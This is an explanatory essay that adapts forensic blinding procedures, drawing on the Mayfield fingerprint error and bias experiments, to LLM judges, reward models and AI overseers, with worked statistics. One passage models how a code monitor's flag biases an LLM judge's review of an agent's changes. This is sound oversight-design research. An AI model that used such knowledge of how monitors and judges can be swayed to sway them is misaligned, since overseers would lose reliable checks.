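# Shielding AI graders from task-irrelevant context: adapting the blinding procedures of forensic science

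## How forensic laboratories shield examiners from case information

Blinding means withholding specified information from whoever is judging something, so that it cannot influence their judgment. Many sciences commonly use it. Forensic laboratories, which examine fingerprints, DNA, handwriting and other traces for the police and the courts, adopted it late and only in part. Their experience is relevant to the newer problem of blinding AI systems, which now judge a great deal of work and can also receive information unrelated to its quality.

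An AI grader is any AI system that outputs a verdict or score on other work. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, prompted to score a piece of work or choose between several. A reward model gives responses numerical scores, which developers use to train another model to produce high-scoring kinds of response more often. An AI overseer reviews another AI system's actions or results, sometimes with tools for checking them. The input to any of these graders may include information besides the work itself, such as the name of the model that produced it, an earlier reviewer's score, or a remark about what will happen if the work fails. Context contamination occurs when such information changes the verdict on the same work.

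Forensic examiners, like AI graders, can be given information that is irrelevant to their task. A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged mark from a crime scene, with a clean print from a known person, and decides whether the same finger made both. Some background helps. A print from a curved surface looks wider than one from a flat surface, as Cuellar, Mauro and Luby note in *A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis* (2021), so the examiner should know about the surface. The suspect's criminal record is task-irrelevant because it explains nothing about how the ridges look, even if the record is accurate and would help someone guess who committed the crime. Yet fingerprint examiners learn of it over 40% of the time, according to the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror in *Biased and Biasing* (2025).

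### The Mayfield error

On 11 March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag connected with the attack and sent an image of it to the FBI. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, ran the image through a computer system that searches a very large database for the closest candidates. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth among the 20 candidates from the criminal file. On 19 March the FBI Laboratory declared Mayfield the source of the print. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed.

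The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. An independent, court-appointed expert agreed with the identification. On 19 May, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released from custody the next day, and the FBI apologised.

The US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reconstructed these events in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Its chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* starts with the coincidence that the two men's fingerprints were unusually alike. Ten of the features that the FBI used to identify Mayfield were features that other FBI examiners later used to identify Daoud. Database searches make such coincidences more likely because they pick out the prints that most resemble the one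 in question.

Before the search, Green marked seven features on the latent print without having seen Mayfield's print. After seeing it, he changed the type or position of five of them, each time to agree with Mayfield's print. Comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that Green's first reading had been right for four of those five. He also marked five more features that Daoud's finger does not have. They lay in blurred or ambiguous parts of the latent print, and the investigators concluded that Green saw them there because he had seen Mayfield's print. They called this circular reasoning, because the examiner lets the known print influence how he reads the unknown one and then counts the resulting agreement as evidence of a match. No FBI rule required Green to write down his first reading or to justify changing it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General judged that a firm record of the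 first reading would likely have prevented the circular reasoning.

The evidence is weaker for two better-known explanations, Mayfield's religion and the high profile of the case, which Cuellar and colleagues, for example, list among the causes. Mayfield is a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist, but the examiners knew neither fact on 19 March. They knew both by mid-April, when the Spanish laboratory reported that its own comparison was negative. The investigators thought this knowledge likely contributed to the FBI's failure to reconsider properly. The unit chief conceded that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising.

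A panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI blamed pressure for the error, but the Inspector General's office found too little evidence to support this. Green had searched for matches to seven other prints from the same case under the same pressure and had identified nobody.

The panel also thought that knowing Green's conclusion had biased the two later examiners' checks. The evidence for this is limited, because the verifier declined to be interviewed and left no notes on his reasoning. The unit chief, however, said that knowing his colleagues' conclusions had biased his own review.

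### Experiments on examiners

A single case with several causes cannot isolate the effect of context. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tried to isolate it in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, using the notoriety of the Mayfield case as the context. They recruited five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience, who had each agreed to be tested at some point in the following twelve months without knowing when. For each expert, the researchers retrieved an archived pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in real casework in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

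A colleague then gave each expert the old pair and described it as the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts worked in their usual surroundings, with their usual equipment and no time limit, and were told to ignore the background and judge the prints alone. Three now declared a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one repeated the original judgment.

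Five people is a very small sample, and nobody gave the experts their old prints a second time without the Madrid story. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves on the same prints anyway, as Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) point out in *The forensic confirmation bias*, so some of the four changes may have been unrelated to context. The context was also extreme, since it came close to telling the experts the answer. Dror and colleagues anticipated the objection about sample size. They argued that if they had tested ten times as many experts and found no further changes, roughly a tenth would still have proved susceptible, but this assumes that the Madrid story caused all four changes.

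Milder context had a smaller effect. Slides from the National Academies describe a follow-up from the same year in which Dror and Charlton gave six experienced examiners more ordinary cues. Each examiner judged eight sets of prints. For some sets they were told that the suspect had confessed, and for others that the suspect had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments. This seems a better guide to everyday casework than the earlier study's four out of five, though the sample was also small.

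The case for shielding rests on more than these two experiments. In 2019 Cooper and Meterko, researchers at the Innocence Project, an organisation that works on wrongful convictions, published a systematic review, *Cognitive bias research in forensic science*. It covers 29 studies in 14 disciplines. Eleven studies dealt with fingerprints, and the other 13 disciplines had one to three each. In 22 studies the analyses included practising examiners or trainees, in a few cases alongside students. Most of the rest used students or members of the public.

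In nine studies, information about the suspect or the crime influenced practitioners or trainees. How the examiner received comparison samples influenced them in four studies, and knowing an earlier conclusion did so in four. Cooper and Meterko judged two of the 29 studies too flawed to be useful evidence. Outside fingerprints, the evidence is broad but shallow. Curley, Munro and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Cognitive Bias in Forensic Decisions*, were more reserved about the whole literature, warning that flawed methods and artificial settings limit how far it applies to real laboratories.

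Stewart and Kukucka tested whether background information affects facial recognition, where software compares an image of an unknown person with a database and a person then decides among the candidates it returns. They recruited 156 members of the public online and excluded seven who guessed the purpose of the study, leaving 149. In one task, each participant compared a robber's face with three candidates, to whom the researchers had randomly assigned different background facts: one had past convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison during the robbery, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. All the candidates were presumably innocent, so any choice was a mistake. Of the 84 participants who picked somebody, 51.2% chose the candidate with the convictions, 26.2% the prisoner and 22.6% the coastguard. If the background had made no difference, each would have been chosen about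 a third of the time.

In the other task, the random information was a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84 that the software had supposedly calculated. Participants rated the candidate with the top score as the closest resemblance, with an average of 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the other two. But the scores did not affect whom they identified. The 110 participants who picked somebody split almost evenly among the three candidates, at 34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6%.

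The experiment cannot show that a story biases people more than a number does, because the two tasks also used faces of different races. All the faces in the first task were of Black men and all those in the second were of White men, and most of the participants were White. The participants also paid poor attention, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a check of what they had seen.

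Numbers and rankings can also influence professionals. In an earlier fingerprint study that Stewart and Kukucka recount, researchers shuffled the candidate lists from a database search before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was listed first and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Across this research, context influences judgments most when the comparison is hard and has little effect when the prints or bite marks are clear.

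Context can sometimes help people make correct decisions. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people short videos of someone walking down a corridor, then asked whether a face belonged to the person in the video. Before some decisions, participants read that a person exceptionally good at recognising faces had already found a match. When the face did match, this statement made participants more accurate, quicker and more confident.

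Stewart and Kukucka argue for withholding even information that may be correct, because a court hires examiners for their expertise. Suppose a suspect confesses, and knowing this leads an examiner to call a doubtful fingerprint comparison a match. The jury treats the confession and the match as two separate pieces of evidence, and so in effect counts the confession twice. The argument is strong when someone else combines the evidence afterwards, but weaker when the examiner's verdict is final.

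### Five levels of biasing information

Task-irrelevant information can reach an examiner by several routes, and a remedy that blocks one may not block another. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) sorts these routes into five levels, building on an earlier four-level scheme. The table gives a forensic example of each level and a counterpart for AI graders. The AI examples show only where such information could enter, and whether it changes a verdict must be measured.

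| Level | Forensic example | Counterpart with an AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace evidence | The words in a handwriting sample reveal the nature of the crime | An essay contains its author's remark that an expert has praised it |
| 2. Reference material | The examiner studies the suspect's print before the smudged one from the scene | An LLM judge receives a model answer together with the answer it is to score |
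| 3. Case information | The file mentions the suspect's past convictions | The prompt includes the score that an earlier reviewer gave |
| 4. Base-rate expectations | A pathologist who has often ruled one type of death a homicide leans that way in the next case | A reward model gives extra credit for length because longer answers usually won in its training data |
| 5. Organisation | An expert's conclusions favour the side that hired the expert | The instructions tell an AI overseer that the company needs the system under review to pass |

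Case information is the easiest to withhold, because examiners can do their work without it. The first two levels are harder. A handwriting examiner has to look at the writing, which exposes the examiner to its meaning. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print at some point, even though Green's revisions show that seeing it can change the examiner's analysis.

Base-rate expectations and organisational pressures come from the examiner's past and workplace, so removing information from the case file does not change them. At the FBI laboratory, for example, the unit chief told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had not had to settle any disagreements between examiners and verifiers in thousands of identifications since taking the post in 2001. A verifier there had every reason to expect a match before looking, and disagreeing meant asking a supervisor to decide which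 of two colleagues had made a mistake.

Dror has since extended the list to eight sources of bias, adding training, personal history and human nature. These additions concern the examiner rather than the case, and blinding does little to counter them.

### Why laboratories do not rely on willpower

The simplest safeguard would be to tell examiners about bias and ask them to resist it, and many examiners think this is enough. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 experienced examiners in 21 countries. Most believed either that they were immune to bias or that they could reduce it by willpower alone, and fewer than half supported blind testing. Many accepted that bias affects other examiners or other fields, but not themselves or their own field.

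A survey of beliefs cannot show that the beliefs are wrong, but the experiments come closer to showing this. The five experts in the 2006 experiment had clear instructions to ignore the Madrid story, yet four of them still changed their conclusions. Curley and colleagues describe earlier research in which people saw a made-up verdict attributed to a facial recognition program, then judged whether two photographs showed the same face. The verdict swayed them even though the researchers had asked them to disregard it.

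Experience also doesn't seem to help much. Stewart and Kukucka found only one direct comparison between experienced crime scene investigators and undergraduates, and biasing information had the same effect on both groups. The same few researchers, especially Dror and Kukucka, recur as authors across this literature, so the findings are less independent of one another than one would expect from their number.

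Willpower probably fails because context acts before deliberate judgment begins. Expectations direct attention and shape what a person sees in an ambiguous image, mostly without the person's awareness. An examiner can resolve to disregard a suspect's print and still read a blur as a ridge ending where that print has one. Dror adds that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it, just as trying not to think of something brings it to mind. He also warns against assuming that technology or AI removes the problem, because the software itself may be biased.

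Laboratories that take the problem seriously therefore change what the examiner sees, and when. Researchers who worked with bloodstain and handwriting analysts grouped the available procedures into three families in *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018):

- A context manager, whom forensic writers usually call a case manager, learns everything about the case and passes on only what the examiner needs.
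- Sequential unmasking holds back information that is necessary but biasing, such as the suspect's print, until the examiner has recorded a first judgment of the trace.
- In blind re-examination, a second examiner who has seen neither the context nor the first result repeats the key judgments.

These procedures address different parts of the problem. A context manager can keep a criminal record out of the file, but an examiner comparing the handwriting in a threat will still read what it says. Sequential unmasking is meant to prevent the circular reasoning that misled Green. Blind re-examination would have given the FBI a verifier who did not know what answer to expect, and the FBI's panel recommended it after the Mayfield error.

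Laboratories have been slow to adopt these tools. In a 2009 report, the US National Academy of Sciences criticised forensic scientists for doing too little about bias, and six years later Dror and colleagues could point to only a few laboratories that used some of them. One practical difficulty is that someone has to decide, before the examiner opens the file, which facts the examination requires.

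## Deciding what a grader needs to know

The usual rule for deciding which facts an examination requires comes from *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015), by the National Commission on Forensic Science, a US federal advisory body. The philosophers Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) write in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective* that forensic scientists now widely regard the rule as the gold standard.

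### The Commission's definition

Information is task-relevant if a competent examiner needs it to draw conclusions (i) about the propositions in question, (ii) from the physical evidence designated for examination, and (iii) by correctly applying an accepted method. Information that fails any of these conditions is task-irrelevant.

In forensic science, a proposition is a claim that someone has asked the examiner to assess. It may concern where a trace came from ("this suspect left this print") or what produced it ("this bloodstain came from coughing"). Examiners need different information for different propositions. The equivalent for an AI grader is the question in its instructions. A grader needs to know that the reader is ten to judge whether the reader would understand an explanation, but not to judge whether the explanation is correct.

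The second clause requires the conclusion to come from the designated evidence. A confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, but an examiner can infer this without comparing any prints. The National Commission on Forensic Science even excludes another examiner's finding that the suspect left a print on a different object at the same scene. A person who touched one object may well have touched the other, but that inference requires no skill with fingerprints. For a grader, the designated evidence is the work it has to judge. If the model that wrote an answer usually gets such questions right, this answer is probably right too, but a grader could conclude that without reading the answer.

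The third clause concerns the method, which for a grader is the rubric (the written list of what earns or loses marks) and any checks its designers prescribed, such as running a program's tests. An LLM judge that marks an essay down because its style resembles that of other weak essays is using the wrong method, even though it is looking at the right material.

In an AI version of the definition, information would be task-relevant if the grader needs it to answer the question it was asked, from the work it was given, by correctly applying the accepted grading method.

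The Commission also gives a mathematical version. Let E be the observed features of the evidence, P the proposition and NP its negation. Information is task-relevant if it could help the examiner assess p(E|P), the probability of seeing those features if the proposition is true, or p(E|NP), the probability of seeing them if it is false. By this test, the shape of the surface that held the print is relevant, but the suspect's criminal record is not, because if he left the print, the two prints should look alike whether or not he has a record.

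For graders, the formula permits more information than the three clauses do. Suppose one model's wrong answers tend to be long and confident and another's tend to be short. The probability of a long, confident, wrong answer then depends on which model wrote it, so the formula would allow the grader to see the model's name. The clauses would exclude the name, provided that the grader can apply the rubric without it.

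Relevance also changes over the course of an investigation. The Commission distinguishes three phases. In the preliminary phase, investigators decide what to collect and test. In the analytic phase, examiners study particular items. In the evaluative phase, experts help police and lawyers interpret the results. A witness's account may be useful in the first and last phases, but it should not influence how an examiner compares two prints. An AI pipeline, the chain of programs that passes work along and acts on the verdicts, has similar phases. A user's complaint is a good reason to send an answer to an LLM judge, but the judge does not need to read the complaint.

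### Why informative facts may still be withheld

The confession that a jury in effect counts twice is an example of what the criminologist William Thompson called the criminalist's paradox in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011). An examiner who uses the rest of the case file may be right more often, yet make the court more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

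A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose an AI agent writes changes to a company's software, and one change in ten contains a serious fault. The prior odds of a fault are then 1:9. A monitor, which is a separate program that watches the agent, flags 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. A flag is therefore six times as probable if there is a fault as if there is none, and this number is its likelihood ratio. An LLM judge reads the code and reports a problem in 50% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, which gives its reading a likelihood ratio of 5. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them by multiplication:

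posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the reading

If the judge has not seen the flag, the odds of a fault are 1/9 × 6 × 5 = 30/9, a probability of 30/39, or about 77%, compared with 40% from the flag alone and about 36% from the reading alone.

If the judge sees the flag and counts it in its report, the strength of the report becomes 6 × 5 = 30. The pipeline treats 30 as the strength of the judge's reading alone and still multiplies by the flag's 6. The odds become 1/9 × 6 × 30 = 20, a probability of about 95%. About 23 of every 100 changes with this evidence are sound, but the pipeline's probability implies only about five.

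The judge in this example has weighed the evidence correctly. The error comes from the second multiplication, and a pipeline that used the judge's report alone would arrive at the right answer of 77%. Showing the judge everything and combining nothing afterwards would therefore work, but only if the judge gives the flag exactly the right weight. If the weight is wrong, nobody downstream can tell from the verdict how far off it is, so nobody can correct for it. Keeping the flag from the judge avoids this problem.

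The calculation assumes that the flag and the reading are independent once we know whether there is a fault. Among faulty changes, the judge must be no more likely to report a problem in the flagged ones than in the others, and the same must hold among sound changes. Blinding removes only the dependence that comes from seeing the flag, so this assumption can fail even when the judge is blind. If the monitor and the judge run on the same underlying model, both may report a problem in the same harmless but odd-looking code. In the extreme case, where the judge's reading adds nothing to the flag, the correct probability is 40%, but multiplying the two ratios still gives 77%.

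Double counting can also hide an error. Gebharter and Sikorski imagine a fingerprint examiner whose comparison slightly favours a match. The examiner then learns that a DNA test on the same weapon excluded the suspect, and reports no match. The court sees two results in agreement and acquits a guilty person. Had the examiner reported the match, the conflict might have led the court to ask for more tests. Disagreement between a monitor and a judge is useful for the same reason, because it can prompt a human to review the case. But a judge that has seen the monitor's flag is less likely to disagree.

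Some legal scholars divide the work between expert and court in the same way. According to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), they want experts to report likelihood ratios and leave the probability of guilt to the judge and jury, who have the rest of the evidence. In an AI pipeline, the program or person that combines the results has the court's role.

Gebharter and Sikorski support the principle behind the Commission's formula but find that, in some causal structures, the formula admits information that the court then counts a second time. In software review, an error log could be double counted in this way. The AI judge may need the log to understand what the code did, while the pipeline also treats the log as a separate sign of a fault. In that case, the pipeline should stop counting the log separately rather than withhold it from the judge.

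### The dispute over helpful context

In a 2019 review, Curley and colleagues questioned whether examiners should work without the rest of the case file, arguing that task-irrelevant context does not always cause errors and may sometimes help. In one experiment they described, more severe crimes made participants more willing to declare a match but left their overall accuracy unchanged. They added that real casework probably contains more matches than non-matches, so a bias towards declaring a match could produce more correct answers. They also cited forensic scientists who warn that an examiner who knows nothing about the case may run useless tests.

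Thompson (2020), in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, objected that the review never adopted a clear definition of task relevance. He argued that the Commission's definition clearly separates relevant from irrelevant information, and that the claim that irrelevant information can be helpful comes from ignoring this definition. Thompson does not deny that such information can make an examiner more accurate, but he argues that the examiner gains this accuracy by going beyond forensic expertise.

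In their *Reply* to Thompson's letter, the psychologists argued that the line between task-relevant and task-irrelevant information is less clear than it looks, because relevance changes with the phase of the investigation and because nobody has a good model of how probable a set of fingerprint features is when the suspect is *not* the source. They added that ignoring base rates is itself a well-known bias, and that context allows a "sanity check". An examiner who knows that a result conflicts with everything else in the case may look again and discover that someone mixed up the samples. But they did not recommend that examiners routinely use task-irrelevant information, and they accepted the criminalist's paradox as an important argument against doing so.

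Thompson has the stronger argument, at least where someone combines the evidence later. Choosing the right tests belongs to the preliminary phase, in which the Commission already allows context. A context manager can do the sanity check by noticing that two results conflict and ordering a fresh examination without telling the examiner why. The base rate is real information, but it is the prior odds in the calculation above, and including it in both the examiner's judgment and the court's distorts the result. The *Reply* suggests teaching jurors that pieces of evidence may be linked. That would help, but jurors would also need to know how much the examiner relied on the other evidence, which the examiner may not know.

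Context can also raise a grader's accuracy when the grader contributes nothing of its own. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) quotes the psychologist Jeff Kukucka's reply to the same critics. Kukucka pointed out that a person with no training in fingerprints could score respectably by always repeating the DNA result, but nobody would call that person an expert. An LLM judge that copied a good earlier judge would likewise score well on accuracy while adding nothing to the pipeline.

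The critics have a point about evidence. Sikorski and Gebharter acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether examiners' use of irrelevant information leads to worse verdicts in court, and doubt that such a study is possible. The evidence that it does comes from simulation and from research on how faulty forensic results contribute to wrongful convictions.

People may also apply a clear definition differently. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, asked 183 analysts from four groups of disciplines to classify 16 types of information as essential, irrelevant, or something they would review if available. According to a summary of the same title by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, analysts within a discipline agreed completely on only three of the 64 combinations of discipline and information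 type, and directly contradicted one another on 45. On 36 of the 64, though, more than three-quarters of the analysts gave the same answer. Most analysts, other than crime scene investigators, considered personal details about suspects and victims irrelevant. Still, according to figures the *Reply* takes from this survey, between 19.5% and 30.1% would review a confession, which the Commission names as a plain example of irrelevant information.

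Gardner and colleagues conclude that each discipline has to agree on what is relevant before laboratories can manage context properly. In the meantime, paperwork often determines what examiners see. A separate study, *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?* (Gardner, Kelley and colleagues, 2019), examined the forms that accompany fingerprints to the laboratory. About one form in six called for information with a high potential for bias and no discernible relevance to the comparison. In *What types of information can and do latent print examiners review?* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2023), 76.1% of the 284 examiners surveyed had access to the suspect's name. An LLM judge's prompt template works like such a form. If the template has a field for the author's name, every judge that uses it receives the name, whether or not anyone decided that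 it should.

### When the context is part of the question

A grader that sees only the response often cannot judge it properly. Many AI systems answer questions from retrieved documents or summarise a text the user supplies, and a grader can tell whether a summary is faithful only by comparing it with the original.

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built a test of LLM judges for such tasks, called ContextualJudgeBench. It consists of 2,000 pairs of responses, each with the user's request and a source text, and the judge has to pick the better response. The criteria apply in a fixed order:

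1. If one response declines to answer, the judge decides whether the source text contained enough to answer the question.
2. If both responses give an answer, the more faithful one wins, meaning the one whose claims the source text supports.
3. If they are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If they are equally complete, the more concise one wins.

The pairs fall into eight groups of about 250, five for question answering and three for summaries. In one example, the source text describes a basketball draft. One response keeps to the text, while the other adds an unsupported claim about a later draft. A judge without the text could only check the claim against what it learned in training, which might not reveal the problem because a claim can be true and still be unfaithful to its source.

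Xu and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed, and gave credit only if the judge chose correctly both times. Guessing would score 25%. The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. It scored 96.0% when the source text contained the answer and it had to prefer the response that gave it, but only 48.4% when the text did not contain the answer and it had to prefer the refusal. Judges tended to favour a substantive answer over a correct refusal. Newer models have since replaced all 20, so these scores are a poor guide to current judges, but the tasks still show why a source text can be indispensable.

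Judges given the right context did not always use it as instructed. For six judges that explained their choices, Xu and colleagues had another model check whether each correct choice rested on the correct criterion. When only the choices that passed this check counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. Accuracy also tended to fall as the source texts and responses grew longer, which is another reason to leave out material the grader does not need.

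Forensic science has similar tasks. A pathologist ruling on manner of death has to decide whether it was a homicide, a suicide or an accident, and a bullet wound alone may not be enough to tell. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, a study of single gunshot wounds, participants relied more on the circumstances of the death than on the autopsy, and they revised their first conclusions to fit those circumstances. This may be reasonable for a ruling on manner of death, which usually draws on many kinds of information, but it would be a serious failing if the task were to describe the wound.

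Withholding too much can do harm. After a police officer killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck, the pathologist chose not to watch the video of the death before the autopsy, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer criticised this decision in *Re: Letter to the Editor* (2021). They argued that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point of the investigation, and that nobody should hide them at any stage.

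They also proposed a thought experiment that keeps the facts of the restraint the same but swaps the identities of the people involved, so that a large Black man kneels on the neck of a slight, handcuffed white woman. The cause of death should not change, so any temptation to change it shows which details are likely to bias the investigation. The same exercise works for graders. Changing the name of the model that wrote an answer should not change the correct score, but changing the document that the answer was meant to summarise may well change it.

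### An inventory for one grading job

Relevance alone does not settle when a grader should see an item, because needed information can also bias. The expanded form of Linear Sequential Unmasking, or LSU-E, is a forensic procedure for ordering information. It adds two other criteria, and Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned the three into a worksheet:

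- Biasing power is how strongly the item pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how far the item means the same thing to different people. Dror would have a detective watch camera footage before reading eyewitness testimony, for example.
- Relevance is how essential the item is to the task.

The worksheet's user lists each item and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and notes how to limit any harm. High numbers are bad, so the second and third ratings in effect measure subjectivity and irrelevance. Items with high ratings should come late or not at all. Quigley-McBride and colleagues don't specify a cut-off or a formula for combining the ratings.

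Suppose a tenants' advice service uses an AI assistant to answer renters' questions, and an LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for how correct and complete its legal content is. A renter tells the assistant where she lives and how long she has rented, and asks how much notice her landlord must give to end the tenancy. The prompt template currently sends the judge nine items.

| Item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Decision |
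|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: the renter's question | 1 | 2 | 1 | Give |
| Response: the assistant's answer | 1 | 3 | 1 | Give |
| Rubric | 2 | 2 | 1 | Give |
| User's situation: her location and length of tenancy | 2 | 1 | 1 | Give |
| Reference answer by a housing lawyer | 4 | 2 | 1 | Delay |
| Author: the model that wrote the answer | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold |
| Earlier score: 2 out of 5 from another judge | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold |
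| Reviewer's note: "Looks wrong, and the law changed in spring" | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold the opinion, check the fact |
| Stakes: a low score will delay the product's launch | 5 | 1 | 5 | Withhold |

Several ratings come from the nearest forensic equivalent in Quigley-McBride and colleagues, who rate another examiner's decision 4, 3 and 5, for instance, and the knowledge that someone's case depends on the result 5, 1 and 5. The other ratings are estimates. The rule for each decision is to withhold whatever the task does not require and to delay any required item with high biasing power. Objectivity helps to order the remaining items, but it cannot justify including one. The delay to the launch, for example, is objective but has no bearing on whether the legal advice is correct.

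The reference answer corresponds to the suspect's fingerprint. The judge may need it, since the judge's knowledge of the law may be out of date, but a judge that reads it first may look for the lawyer's wording and mark down a correct answer that is worded differently. The judge should therefore see the reference answer only after recording its own reading of the response.

The reviewer's note mixes an opinion with a checkable fact. The judge should not see the opinion, for the same reason it should not see the earlier score. The change in the law is relevant to grading, because an answer based on the old law is wrong. A context manager can confirm the change and make sure the reference answer reflects it, without passing on the reviewer's opinion.

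The service can still use much of what it withholds from the judge. The author's record of past mistakes can set the prior odds. The earlier score can enter as a separate likelihood ratio if the two judges are independent enough. The stakes matter to whoever decides what to do with the result. If a wrong answer could make a renter lose her home, the service might withdraw any answer with a 20% chance of being wrong, but the stakes are no reason for the judge to score the answer lower.

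The inventory entry for the user's situation depends on the exact grading question. Suppose the renter never mentioned her location and the service knows it only from her account. A judge needs the location to decide whether the answer is right for this renter. But if the question is whether the assistant did well with what it was told, the judge should not have the location, because it would mark the assistant down for missing something the assistant could not have known. Whoever fills in the inventory should therefore write down the grading question first.

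The person who rates the items should ideally not be the examiner, CSAFE reports, since rating an item means reading it. For the same reason, a developer should not ask the judge to sort its own input and then grade in the same session. Screening is easier in an AI pipeline because the same fields recur in every case, so a developer can rate most of them once. Free text, such as the reviewer's note, still needs screening case by case.

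The ratings for biasing power are the least certain part of the inventory because they come from research on people. An LLM judge may ignore a threat to the launch that would worry a human examiner, or follow a label that a human would dismiss. A developer can replace these estimates with measurements by running the judge on the same answers with and without each item.

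## Testing whether context changes a verdict

LLM judges sometimes change their verdicts on identical input, and even uninformative text can affect them, so just counting the verdicts that change when a grader sees an item of context can mislead. A good test includes extra runs to measure both effects.

### The paired test

1. Freeze the work. Save the exact text of every item, and keep the judge, rubric and settings the same throughout. If the judge has tools, it should start with the same files each time.
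2. Judge every item blind, with only the task-relevant information.
3. Judge every item again with one piece of context added. Adding two at once would make it impossible to tell which of them mattered.
4. Repeat the blind run. Any verdicts that differ between the two blind runs are noise.
5. Run the test with a placebo, a neutral text with the same length, format and position as the context. For the reviewer's note "Looks wrong, and the law changed in spring", a placebo might be "Filed today, and the office moved in spring".
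6. Compare the verdicts with the ground truth, meaning correct verdicts from an independent source, such as a program's test results or experts who have not seen the context.

The verdict shift is the change in the rate of a given verdict, such as "pass", between the blind run and the run with context. It requires no ground truth, but it is zero whenever equal numbers of verdicts change in each direction, even if many change. The harmful flip rate is the share of correct blind verdicts that context makes wrong, and the helpful flip rate is the share of wrong blind verdicts that context makes right.

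Suppose a judge passes or fails 200 answers, and the test gives these results:

| | Right with context | Wrong with context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when blind | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Wrong when blind | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. The harmful flip rate is 10% (16 of 160 right verdicts), and the helpful flip rate is 20% (8 of 40 wrong verdicts). Accuracy falls despite the higher helpful rate because the judge started with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

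McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference. It ignores the 176 items that stayed right or stayed wrong and compares the two kinds of change:

(16 − 8)² / (16 + 8) = 2.67

If the context had no effect on accuracy, a value this large would occur about one time in ten (p ≈ 0.10). Researchers usually require a probability below one in twenty, which corresponds to a value above 3.84. So 200 items are too few to establish whether the context affects accuracy. If the percentages in the table are the true ones, the developer would need about 590 items for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations of language models, can estimate the required number in advance.

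The same 200 items may be enough to show that the context changes verdicts. Suppose 20 of the 24 changes went from fail to pass and the other four from pass to fail. The verdict shift is then 8 percentage points, and McNemar's statistic for the verdicts themselves is (20 − 4)² / 24 = 10.7, with p about 0.001. The developer would know that the context makes the judge more lenient, but not whether it makes the judge less accurate.

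Noise inflates both flip rates, which makes them harder to interpret, but it does not bias the change in accuracy. Suppose a second blind run also turns 8 of the 160 correct verdicts wrong. Half of the 16 harmful flips may then be noise. The helpful flips are even more doubtful. Two blind runs have the same expected accuracy, so the second run will probably also correct about 8 wrong verdicts, as many as the context appeared to correct.

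### How much judges vary on their own

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of responses to 29 tasks, judging each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict. Most of the variation came from 15 tasks, which averaged 23.6%, while the other 14 averaged 2.9%.

Those runs used the default temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, the average fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan estimates that at the default temperature, a majority vote needs an average of 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time.

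These figures probably overstate the noise in an ordinary paired test. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, which are hard to separate, and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the changes may reflect the order rather than chance.

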